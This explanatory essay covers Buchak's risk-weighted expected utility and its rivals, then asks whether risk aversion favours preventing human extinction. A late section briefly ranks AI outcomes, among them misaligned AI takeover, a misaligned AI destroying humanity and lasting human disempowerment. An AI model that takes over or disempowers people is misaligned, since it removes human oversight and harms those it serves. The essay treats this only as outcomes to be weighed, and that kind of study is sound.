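# Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility and its bearing on AI priorities

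## What is risk-weighted expected utility, and why might it be rational?

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is a theory of how a rational person chooses between options whose results are uncertain. The philosopher Lara Buchak set it out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as a rival to expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice. On both theories, a choice should depend on how good the possible outcomes are and how probable they are. Buchak thinks a rational person may also give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, which expected utility theory does not allow. Philosophers have since applied REU to ethics, in arguments over whether altruists should prioritise preventing human extinction. REU also bears on whether a capable AI agent must maximise expected utility.

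### Expected utility and the independence axiom

In the orthodox theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. The expected utility (EU) of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On this view, a rational agent prefers the option with the higher EU. An even chance of utility 10 or utility 0 has an EU of 5, so the agent should be indifferent between that gamble and a certain outcome with utility 5.

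The usual argument for maximising this sum rather than some other starts from preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first important list of conditions, or axioms, in 1944. Anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximising the EU of some utility function. Three of the axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles, that the preferences do not run in a circle, and that no outcome is infinitely better than another. The fourth, the independence axiom, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. If you prefer a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo, you must also prefer a coin flip between Rome and staying at home to a coin flip between Oslo and staying at home. You stay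 at home on tails either way, so tails seems to give you no reason to choose one flip over the other.

### Two reasons for disliking risk

EU theory allows caution about money. Someone may prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing because the second $50 would add less utility than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it is the only source of risk aversion within EU theory.

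Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup exactly as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. To represent the second drinker as an expected utility maximiser, we have to say a second cup is worth less to her than the first, which is false.

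A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin supports the same conclusion. An EU maximiser who would reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was, must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. A utility curve bent enough to explain mild caution about small bets therefore implies an absurd degree of it about large ones. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, doubts that this is as damaging as it looks. The theorem assumes that the agent would reject the small bet across a wide range of imagined wealth levels, and Armendt would take it if $100,000 richer. This objection seems right, and it makes Rabin's theorem weaker evidence against EU than the case that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, which needs no assumption about wealth.

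Allais's case consists of two separate choices. In this version a lottery with 100 numbered tickets settles the result.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First choice, risky option | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Second choice, 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Second choice, 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5m in the second. Suppose the utilities are 0 for $0, 1 for $1m and 2 for $5m. The risky option in the first choice has an EU of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09, against 1 for the certain million. An EU maximiser with these utilities would therefore take the risky option in the first choice, as well as the 10% chance of $5m in the second.

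No assignment of utilities can reconcile both preferences with expected utility theory. With the utility of $0 set at 0, preferring the certain million means that u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m). Preferring the 10% chance of $5m means that 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality. The table shows how the preferences violate independence. Within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and the payoffs on tickets 1 to 11 are the same in the second choice as in the first.

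In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) lists three ways to respond to the common preferences that EU doesn't fit. One can call them irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that EU fits, or give up EU, as Buchak does.

### How the risk function works

Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) introduces risk-weighted expected utility with the example of a man choosing between a dull, stable job and a risky start-up. The stable job has utility 4 for certain. The start-up fails with probability 0.2 (utility 1), does moderately well with probability 0.5 (utility 4), does very well with probability 0.29 (utility 6) and is an amazing success with probability 0.01 (utility 7). The start-up's expected utility (EU) is 4.01, just above the stable job's 4, so an EU maximiser joins the start-up.

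We can also reach 4.01 by building up from the worst case. He is sure of at least utility 1. With probability 0.8 he gets at least 3 more, with probability 0.3 at least 2 more on top of that, and with probability 0.01 a final 1. So the EU is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. This only rearranges the sum, but each gain in utility is now weighted by the probability of getting at least that much.

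Buchak's proposal is to let the agent decide how much those probabilities count. A risk function, r, turns each one into a weight. Order the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. EU is the special case where r(p) = p. An agent is risk-avoidant if r is convex, which means that gains count for proportionally less as they become less likely. With the convex function r(p) = p², the start-up scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, well below the stable job's 4. Someone with the concave function r(p) = √p seeks risk and scores the start-up at 4.88.

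An agent with the risk attitude r(p) = p² gives the worse side of a coin flip three quarters of the weight and the better side one quarter. In *Risk and Rationality*, another review of the book, Ahmed considers a flip that wins or loses $1, for an agent who values every dollar equally. Its REU is −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. She would accept the bet if the loss were 67 cents smaller or the prize $2 larger. She also avoids the trap in Rabin's theorem. She turns down the bet of $100 against $110, but she will risk $1,000 on a coin flip once the prize exceeds $3,000.

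Risk-weighted expected utility can accommodate the Allais preferences. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 again, and r(p) = p², the certain million scores 1. The risky option in the first choice gives a 99% chance of at least $1m and a 10% chance of $5m, so it scores slightly less, at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5m scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1m scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. Lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by about 0.02, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by about 0.002.

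With this risk function, the Allais pattern appears only if $5m has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1m. If utility were proportional to money, $5m would have five times the utility, and the agent would choose the chance at $5m both times. The example therefore needs both diminishing utility and the risk function, which play separate roles.

### What the representation theorem proves

Buchak's representation theorem separates an agent's attitude to risk from her beliefs about probability, so a risk-avoidant agent need not be a pessimist who overestimates the chance of bad outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy a certain set of axioms, she can be represented as maximising REU with a unique probability function and a unique risk function, r. Her utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. We can infer which of two events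 she thinks more likely from which she would rather bet on, and we can infer r from how much a change in what she gets in the best event matters to her, given that event's probability. Two people can therefore agree about the odds and the value of the prizes but choose differently because their risk functions differ.

The axioms are strictly weaker than those of EU theory. Buchak weakens a separability axiom, the counterpart of independence for gambles on events. She keeps it only for gambles that are comonotonic, meaning that the events have the same order from worst to best in each gamble. The restricted axiom doesn't cover the Allais gambles, because ticket 1 is the worst ticket to hold in the risky option of the first choice but a winner in the 11% chance of $1m, where tickets 12 to 100 are the worst.

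Much of the formal theory is older than the book. In 1982, the economist John Quiggin published a theory of "anticipated utility" in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Such theories have since been called "rank-dependent". In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes REU as a generalisation of Quiggin's theory from objective probabilities to an agent's own degrees of belief. Economists developed many alternatives to EU to describe how people actually choose. Buchak makes the more contentious claim that people who choose this way can be fully rational.

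The theorem does not establish that claim, because its axioms can still be disputed. Ahmed gives an example of what the weakened axiom allows. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y. One bet gives you X if a coin lands heads and a fixed prize if it lands tails. The other gives you Y on heads and the same prize on tails. It seems obvious that you should take the first bet, yet REU allows a rational agent to take the second. Buchak accepts a weaker principle, that you must prefer an option if it is at least as good in every fully specified state of the world and better in some. This doesn't require you to take the first bet, because there may be states in which Y wins the draw and X does not.

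### Attitude to risk as a part of practical reasoning

Buchak defends the theory by arguing that an agent's beliefs and desires don't settle which means she should take to her ends. Suppose one action guarantees something she wants a little, while another might get her something she wants a great deal or might get her nothing. Even if she knows how much she values each outcome and how likely each action is to bring it about, she still has to decide how much to prioritize a secure minimum over a chance at something much better. In a passage that Armendt quotes, Buchak calls this a judgment about "what strategy to take towards realizing his ends as a whole". The risk function represents that judgment, which is a third ingredient alongside beliefs and desires.

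EU maximisers make this judgment too, by setting r(p) = p, so that a gain that comes in half of the possible states counts exactly half as much as a guaranteed one. An orthodox theorist can accept this and reply that only r(p) = p is rational. One old argument for that reply was that EU maximisers do better in the long run. That argument gives little support for r(p) = p when someone faces a choice only once, as with the start-up, because she gets a single outcome rather than the average.

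The central question is whether rationality requires a particular risk function or whether agents may differ in their risk functions, as they may in their tastes. The argument from means and ends raises this question but does not show that more than one risk function is rational. For that, Buchak relies on rebutting the arguments for EU one at a time, including the charge that REU maximisers are open to exploitation and will refuse free information. This is a reasonable way to divide the burden of proof, because she accepts that EU maximisers are rational and claims only that some other agents are too.

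### Can redescribed outcomes save EU?

Defenders of EU have long had an easy answer to Allais. They say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing, because it comes with regret. If that outcome is described as "$0 and regret" and given a lower utility, the contradiction disappears. But if outcomes can be described as finely as one likes and given any utility, the same method can make any preference fit EU. Buchak's book argued that every such strategy either has this defect or fails to assign utilities consistently.

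Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, developed an approach that falls between the two. He treats each outcome, together with the gamble it belongs to, as a single, more specific outcome, and multiplies its utility by the ratio of its REU weight to its probability. For example, if an agent with r(p) = p² faces a gamble with utilities 3, 5 and 6 at probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their expected value is 4.14, which equals the REU of the original gamble. The method works for every preference that REU can represent.

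Buchak concedes that the construction is consistent, but the best outcome, with an original utility of 6, now has the lowest new utility. Subtracting 3 from each original utility, which changes none of the agent's preferences, makes the new utilities 0, 2.2 and 1.2, with the best outcome second. Subtracting 5 instead makes them −3.4, 0 and 0.4, with the best outcome first. A quantity that reorders the outcomes when the zero of the scale moves cannot measure how much the agent values them. Buchak argues that it conflates the value of an outcome with the agent's stance towards risk, which REU keeps separate.

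Pettigrew also defends the EU form on the grounds that EU maximisers make better estimates. Consider two bets on a coin toss, one paying 100 units of utility on heads and the other paying 100 on tails. An EU maximiser values each bet at 50, while an agent with r(p) = p² values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the EU maximiser and 6,250 for the other agent. Buchak replies that the value an agent puts on an option is a guide to choice, not a forecast. Weighting the errors equally also assumes that misjudging a good result matters as much as misjudging a bad one, which a risk-avoidant agent denies.

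Someone who regards utility as only a way of representing preferences may not be troubled by the shifting order. But then little of substance is left to dispute, because Pettigrew also considers the preferences of REU maximisers rational. His defence of EU succeeds by making EU permit these preferences, which it was supposed to forbid.

### Betweenness and the size of the stakes

A more awkward challenge comes from philosophers who also think EU is too strict. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object that REU violates an axiom called Betweenness, which requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you are also indifferent between either option and a coin flip to choose between them. With r(p) = p², a certain utility of 1 has an REU of 1, and so does an even chance of 4 or 0. If a fair coin chooses between them, the result is a 25% chance of 0, a 50%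 chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 4, which has an REU of 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75. The agent would therefore give up as much as a quarter of a unit of utility to avoid a coin flip between two options she likes equally.

Independence implies Betweenness, but Betweenness is weaker, so a theory can reject independence, allow the Allais preferences and still keep Betweenness. Williamson and Bottomley defend weighted-linear utility theory, which does this by making an outcome's weight depend on the outcome itself instead of its rank. They can therefore object that Buchak gives up more than the Allais preferences require.

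Buchak's natural reply is the one she gives about independence, that the parts of a gamble have no fixed value apart from the whole. Mixing in the risky option removes the guarantee that made the certain 1 attractive, which explains why the mixture is worse than the certain 1. It does much less to explain why the mixture is worse than the even chance of 4 or 0, since the mixture halves the risk of getting nothing. REU still ranks the mixture below the even chance, because the lost chance of 4 outweighs the added security in its sum, but the appealing idea of wanting a secure minimum no longer supports that ranking. Of the objections to the form of the theory, this one looks the hardest to answer.

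Williamson and Bottomley also object that REU, like EU, makes risk matter in the same way whether someone is gambling for loose change or for millions. Armendt raised the point earlier by comparing a gamble between plus and minus 10 units of utility with one between plus and minus a billion, where minus a billion is something like slow death by torture. Because r depends only on probabilities, it must treat the two alike. If each is an even chance, the agent with r(p) = p² values the small gamble at −5 and the large one at −500 million, each a quarter of the way from the worst result to the best. Armendt asks why it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. The extra caution can't come from the shape of the utility function, since the payoffs are already in utility.

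Buchak can reply in two ways. First, EU also applies one risk function at all stakes, and it requires that function to be r(p) = p, so the complaint is no reason to return to EU. Second, she suggests that if different risk functions governed different areas of life, it would be hard to explain how an agent could compare gambles across areas. Armendt is not persuaded, arguing that a single norm could permit more caution in some areas than in others. The first reply is sound, but it only helps against EU. Buchak needs the second reply against weighted-linear theory, and it is not clear that it works.

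## Does aversion to risk favour preventing human extinction?

Suppose an altruist's utilities measure how good the future is for everyone, and her risk function is convex, so she gives extra weight to the worst ways the future could go. Whether this should make her more eager to prevent human extinction depends on where extinction ranks among them. If nothing worse could happen, preventing extinction is a kind of insurance, which risk-avoidant people value highly. But if humanity could survive into something worse, preventing extinction also makes that outcome more likely, and she may decide that the added risk is too great.

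### Insurance and lottery tickets

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) compares three kinds of programme. Existential insurance lowers the probability of a massively bad event, as campaigns against nuclear weapons aim to do. A steady increase programme, such as handing out mosquito nets, is almost certain to do a small amount of good. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of a massively good event, and her examples include colonising Mars.

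In Buchak's example, the bad event has utility −100, the good event 100 and everything else 0. Insurance moves 0.01 of probability from the bad event to the neutral outcome, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from the neutral outcome to the good event. The steady programme adds just over 1 unit to the neutral outcome. Each raises EU by 1, so an EU maximiser is indifferent between them. Buchak leaves the starting probabilities open. If the good and bad events have a 5% chance each and r(p) = p², the REU of doing nothing is −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.05² × 100 = −9.5, and the programmes compare as follows.

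| Programme | What it changes | REU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Chance of avoiding the bad event rises from 95% to 96% | −7.59 | 1.91 |
| Steady increase | Neutral outcome rises from 0 to 1.11 | −8.50 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Chance of the good event rises from 5% to 6% | −9.39 | 0.11 |

The order is the same for every strictly convex risk function, and a strictly concave one reverses it. So when all three have equal EU, neither caution nor boldness about risk makes the steady programme the best. Buchak finds this surprising, since many people consider the sure thing cautious. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, can explain why they prefer the sure thing. Suppose the insurance might lower the chance of the bad event by between 0.005 and 0.015. An agent with r(p) = p² who assumes the lowest figure gains 0.95 from the insurance,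 slightly less than she gains from the steady programme.

If preventing extinction is insurance of this kind, risk aversion strengthens the case for it. That would favour longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral priorities. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already argued in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that their case for the view still holds under risk aversion.

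### When survival can be worse than extinction

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022; published in *The Monist* in 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which extinction is only the second-worst outcome. The model's unit of utility is one year of one human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
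|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁵, give to an imaginary opposite charity that raises it by the same amount, or do nothing. (The text also mistakenly gives this shift as "one in ten thousand".) When the first charity lowers the probability of extinction, the other three futures gain that probability in proportion to their existing probabilities. The happy future therefore gains a hundred times as much probability as the miserable one.

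An EU maximiser would choose the donation because it is worth about a billion units, while spending the same money on saving a hundred young children would, in Pettigrew's comparison, add about 7,000 years of life. The next table shows how the billion is calculated and how it changes when r(p) = p^1.5.

| Effect of the donation | Change in EU | Change in REU |
|---|---|---|
| Happy future more likely | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
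| Middling future more likely | +1.0 million | +1.5 million |
| Miserable future more likely | −10.1 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

The REU column is each change in EU multiplied by the slope of the risk function at the relevant probability. For p^1.5, the slope is 1.5 × √p. The chance of the happy future is 0.00001, where the slope is about 0.005. The chance of avoiding the miserable future is almost 1, where the slope is about 1.5. A small increase in the chance of misery therefore counts about 316 times as much as an equal increase in the chance of happiness, which outweighs the happy future's hundredfold advantage in probability.

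Nearly all the expected utility of donating to prevent extinction came from a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome. Even if the miserable future were impossible, the agent with r(p) = p^1.5 would value the donation at only about 6 million units. It would still be worth making then, for her and for anyone else whose risk function rises with probability, because it would only move probability from the worst outcome to better ones.

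We can also find how much risk aversion it takes to reverse the verdict. For r(p) = p^k the slope is k × p^(k−1). The factor k multiplies all three effects and drops out, so preventing extinction raises REU when, in millions of units,

1,010 × 0.00001^(k−1) + 1.0 × 0.99^(k−1) > 10.1

Without the small middle term, the two sides are equal when 0.00001^(k−1) = 1/100, which gives k = 1.4. The middle term raises the threshold to about 1.41. This is a moderate degree of caution, since someone with this risk function would be indifferent between 38 units for certain and a coin flip for 100 or nothing.

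### Which assumptions matter

Pettigrew tested how much the conclusion depends on the numbers he chose. For exponents of 1.5 and above, it holds at any starting probability of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. It also holds whether the donation changes that probability by 1 in 10 million or by 1 in 100.

The utilities make more difference. The happy future might contain art and science, while the miserable one contains nothing as bad as they are good. If this makes the happy future valuable enough, preventing extinction is again the better choice. Pettigrew calculates that the happy future's value must increase by a factor of about 2.5 for an exponent of 1.5 and about 8 for 1.6, though the formula above gives about 2.9 and 9. He also supposes that both charities improve the odds among the futures in which humanity survives, making the middling future n times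 as likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future 2n times. For an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction is then the better choice even when n is small. For 1.7, n must be nearly 5, and for 2 even n = 9 is not enough.

Two other numbers look more vulnerable. The middling future has a 99% chance of happening, yet its utility equals only ten years of excellent life for ten billion people, even in versions where humanity lasts a billion years. If its utility equalled two centuries of such life, with everything else unchanged, preventing extinction would be the better choice for every exponent up to at least 60. The probability of the miserable future matters about as much. At 1 in 100 million, an agent with r(p) = p² is almost indifferent. At 1 in a billion, preventing extinction is the better choice for exponents up to at least 200. Both changes have this effect because humanity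 will very probably get at least the middling future, so a convex risk function hardly discounts the benefit of making that outcome likelier. The verdict against preventing extinction therefore depends on assigning very little value to a likely future, as well as on the altruist's aversion to risk.

Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice, and he hopes readers will not redirect their giving because of it. He set out a simpler version, with three futures, in Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021). There he counts himself among those who reject the conclusion and whose task is to find the mistake. He also argues that the conclusion may extend to donors who are not averse to risk, depending on whose attitude to risk should govern a moral choice.

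### Is the mistake in the decision theory?

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks aversion to risk does favour preventing extinction. Ordinary people, he says, would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future is far more likely. He argues that if REU is attractive because it fits the way people respond to risk, then its implication that we should destroy the world in such a case counts heavily against it.

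Pettigrew answered that EU is no more intuitive about the far future, since it can favour a minute increase in the chance of a billion-year future over saving a million lives today. (He put the increase at one in 10¹⁴, but with his own utilities it would have to be nearer one in 10¹¹.) He added that ordinary people may recoil from REU's conclusion because they are not hedonistic utilitarians, which would be no objection to REU. Chappell replied that the objection needs only the belief that the worst futures are as bad as the best are good, and that few people who believed this would agree to destroy the world. The case for EU also never rested on intuition alone, so a counterintuitive result is a weaker objection to it.

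Buchak defends her theory with an argument about means and ends, but she also relies on intuitions about cases like Allais's to make it plausible, so an absurd verdict should lower our confidence in it. How absurd this verdict is depends on the probability of the wonderful future, which Chappell's question leaves out and which is only 1 in 100,000 in the model. If that future had an even chance and the miserable one were still a hundred times less likely, the exponent needed for REU to favour extinction would rise to about 7.7. Someone that cautious would value a coin flip for 100 units or nothing at about half a unit. REU therefore doesn't imply that moderately cautious people should give up a probable utopia to avoid a remote chance of dystopia.

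### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a reply that works even if we accept REU and Pettigrew's utilities. A risk-avoidant altruist wants to make the miserable future less likely, which means making some other outcome more likely. Whatever her risk function, shifting that probability to the middling or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction. Every level of utility is then at least as likely to be reached, and some are more likely, so REU can't be lower. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly on threats such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming, which would also help people alive now.

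This reply is stronger than it first appears, given the numbers in Pettigrew's model. Raising the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁵ lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about 10⁻¹², because that future was already so unlikely. For an agent with r(p) = p^1.5, a project that directly cut the chance of the miserable future by 6 × 10⁻¹³, or six millionths of its present level, would do as much good as that increase in extinction risk. Nobody knows what such a cut would cost, but it is hard to believe that raising the chance of extinction would be the cheapest way to achieve it.

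Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that attempts to hasten extinction could do great damage without ending humanity, making a miserable future more likely. On the same figures, an added risk of misery of 6 × 10⁻¹³ would cancel the whole benefit. This seems to be the best answer to Pettigrew's challenge, but for a sufficiently risk-avoidant altruist who accepts his numbers, making survival go well still has priority over making it more likely.

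Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find one place where REU weakens the case for delay. A surviving humanity might one day be able to prevent bad outcomes on other planets, which looks like a reason to survive. Suppose a distant civilisation has a 30% chance of dystopia (−100) and a 70% chance of utopia (100). With r(p) = p², that gamble has an REU of −2, so the agent would rather replace it with an outcome worth 0. Suppose also that waiting gives humanity an even chance of being able to do so. Waiting then means a 15% chance of −100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 35% chance of 100, which has an REU of −15.5, so the agent prefers not to wait. Betweenness fails here again, since an even mixture of something worth −2 and something worth 0 is worth far less than either, and this looks more like a fault in REU than a reason against delay.

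### Where AI outcomes rank

Neither Buchak nor Pettigrew ranks the outcomes of advanced AI separately, so what follows about AI is mostly inference from their results.

AI could cause human extinction without producing the outcome Pettigrew models, in which nobody is left to flourish or suffer. The AI systems that outlived humanity might have no experiences, in which case the outcome would be worth about as little as he assumes. But enormous numbers of them might be conscious, and the future would then be very good or very bad depending on how their lives went. Preventing this kind of extinction could make a long miserable future less likely instead of more likely. A May 2026 essay, *Not all extinctions are equal*, draws a related distinction between a migration to digital existence and a misaligned AI destroying humanity without its consent and with immense suffering.

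Lasting disempowerment is harder to rank. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as "roughly zero-value", but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention disempowerment by AI as one way humanity could survive into a miserable future. Humans could live comfortably or very badly under systems they don't control, and a risk-avoidant altruist has more reason than an EU maximiser to care which. If she expects them to live comfortably, preventing extinction is worthwhile even when humanity loses control, but it may not be if she expects misery.

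Digital minds would increase both the possible good and the possible harm in the future. In Pettigrew's model, making the happy, middling and miserable futures a thousand times larger leaves the threshold at 1.41, because extinction was already worth almost nothing by comparison. Digital minds would change the verdict by changing how likely each future is. Pettigrew points to livestock, whose numbers grew as their welfare fell, and thinks people might neglect artificial minds in the same way.

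An example with invented numbers shows how much those odds matter. A future of suffering digital minds has utility −100 and a 2% chance, extinction 0 and 10%, comfortable disempowerment 20 and 38%, and flourishing 100 and 50%. An EU maximiser should support a project that slightly lowers the chance of extinction unless more than about 40% of the probability removed from extinction goes to the suffering future, with the rest divided between disempowerment and flourishing in their existing ratio. For a risk-averse agent with r(p) = p², the limit is about 29%. Risk aversion lowers the limit, but when a good future is this likely, she would oppose preventing extinction only if doing so carried a large risk of suffering.

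Recent work on AI policy has mostly asked how much consumption people should give up, or how long they should wait, to avoid catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly if they discount the future little. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and sets aside digital minds. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%. The best launch dates move somewhat later when he lets extra years add less and less utility, which is the kind of risk aversion that expected utility theory permits.

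A risk function would add to that caution. If we treat the 40 and 1,400 years as fixed amounts and value every year equally, r(p) = p² lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 83%. Bostrom gives life after a successful launch a positive value, so death is the worst outcome in his model. The limit would fall further if superintelligence might also leave people alive but miserable, because launching would then risk both misery and extinction. A delay that reduced both risks would appeal to a risk-avoidant person whichever outcome she thought worse.

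## Should altruists be averse to risk, and on whose behalf?

REU permits many risk functions, and in Pettigrew's model the choice between them determines whether preventing extinction is worthwhile. An altruist therefore needs to know which one to use. If she uses her own, as she does in private life, two donors who agree about every fact and value might rightly support opposite causes. Buchak and Pettigrew both argue that someone who chooses for other people should take account of those people's attitudes to risk.

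### Buchak's default

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes a default for choices made on another person's behalf. The chooser should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise choose as the most risk-avoidant reasonable person would. Not every consistent attitude is reasonable. Looking only at the worst case is consistent, for example, but Buchak considers it unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of something better. She speculatively suggests a limit at which the worse half of the possibilities gets about five times the weight of the better half, which means r(0.5) = 1/6, or an exponent of about 2.6.

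Her reason is that nobody could then fault us for taking too much risk with their lives. Suppose you drive a carpool and find that the rear seatbelts are broken. You would need the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but you could fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Buchak admits that she cannot explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too little. She relies on the fact that we ordinarily judge such choices this way.

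In Buchak's climate example, an industrious policy carries a 5% risk of drastic warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for future people, and otherwise gives them 500. A precautionary policy cuts the risk to 1% but otherwise gives them 0. The industrious policy has the higher EU, at −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, however, its risk-weighted expected utility is about −764, against −248 for the precautionary policy. Present people would lose much less from warming and would prefer the industrious policy even with this risk function. But future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake, so Buchak concludes that the policy should be very risk-avoidant.

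Buchak's example doesn't require an exponent as high as 2.6, since any exponent above about 1.2 favours the precautionary policy. The strictness of the default matters more for extinction, because on Pettigrew's numbers preventing extinction stops being worthwhile at an exponent of 1.41, far below 2.6.

In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. She derives a general schema for principles about risk, which can be filled in several ways and applies whether or not we know the other person's attitude to risk. We can see the connection in the REU formula if we replace the probability of getting at least a certain utility with the share of people who get at least that much. A convex r then gives extra weight to the worse off. Her earlier five-to-one limit roughly matched the weight that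 people in a study of medical choices gave to the worse-off half of a group.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too strict. Her principle would forbid you to take a gamble for an acquaintance even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse it. In Pettigrew's view, a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens are cautious enough to object. He also thinks you may choose the riskier holiday destination for a cautious friend if the worst possible outcome is still a good holiday. He therefore limits his own principle to choices that might harm someone.

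Pettigrew supports his view with the example of eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader must decide whether to go on, and if she falls, everyone will be badly injured. She has no time to consult the others, but she knows that they all agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be. Five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes should get more weight than their share of the group.

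His rule combines the risk functions of everyone affected, for example by a weighted average, and gives more weight to the cautious. Suppose the summit is worth 100, turning back 50 and injury 0, and the chance of success is 60%. Five climbers have r(p) = p and three have r(p) = p². With equal weights, the average function gives the climb a score of 51, so the leader should go on. If each cautious climber counts double, the score falls to about 47, and she should turn back.

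Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer a simpler explanation, that she should turn back because we should not expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first asking how he feels about risk in general. Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation, because the patient may well be cautious. The consent explanation fits more of the cases and doesn't require averaging people's attitudes to risk.

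Pettigrew cites studies finding that most people are averse to risk, and he expects this to remain true. He infers that the combined attitude of future people might well be cautious enough that even a risk-neutral donor should not try to prevent extinction. But averaging gives this conclusion much less support than he supposes. An option's REU under an average of several risk functions is the average of its REUs under each of them. In his extinction model, the donation to prevent extinction is worth about 1,001 million units to an EU maximiser, while someone with r(p) = p² counts it as a loss of about 18 million. In a population of these two types, the average favours the donation if EU maximisers have 2% of the total weight. Even if each cautious person counted ten times as much as each neutral one, it would favour the donation if 16% of people were neutral.

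Pettigrew offers the weighted average only as an illustration, and the result depends on the method. If we averaged the exponents instead, an equal mix of the two types would have an exponent of 1.5, which counts against the donation. The climbers' case gives no reason to prefer either method, so his argument about what everyone should do is incomplete until he defends a choice of method.

### When everyone prefers a policy that is no better

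An altruist first needs a reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If these attitudes are only personal judgments about how to pursue one's goals, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to defer to them, unless we are acting as someone's legal proxy or elected representative. If the attitudes instead reflect what is in people's best interest, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see a different problem, which they illustrate with two people and two policies.

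| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

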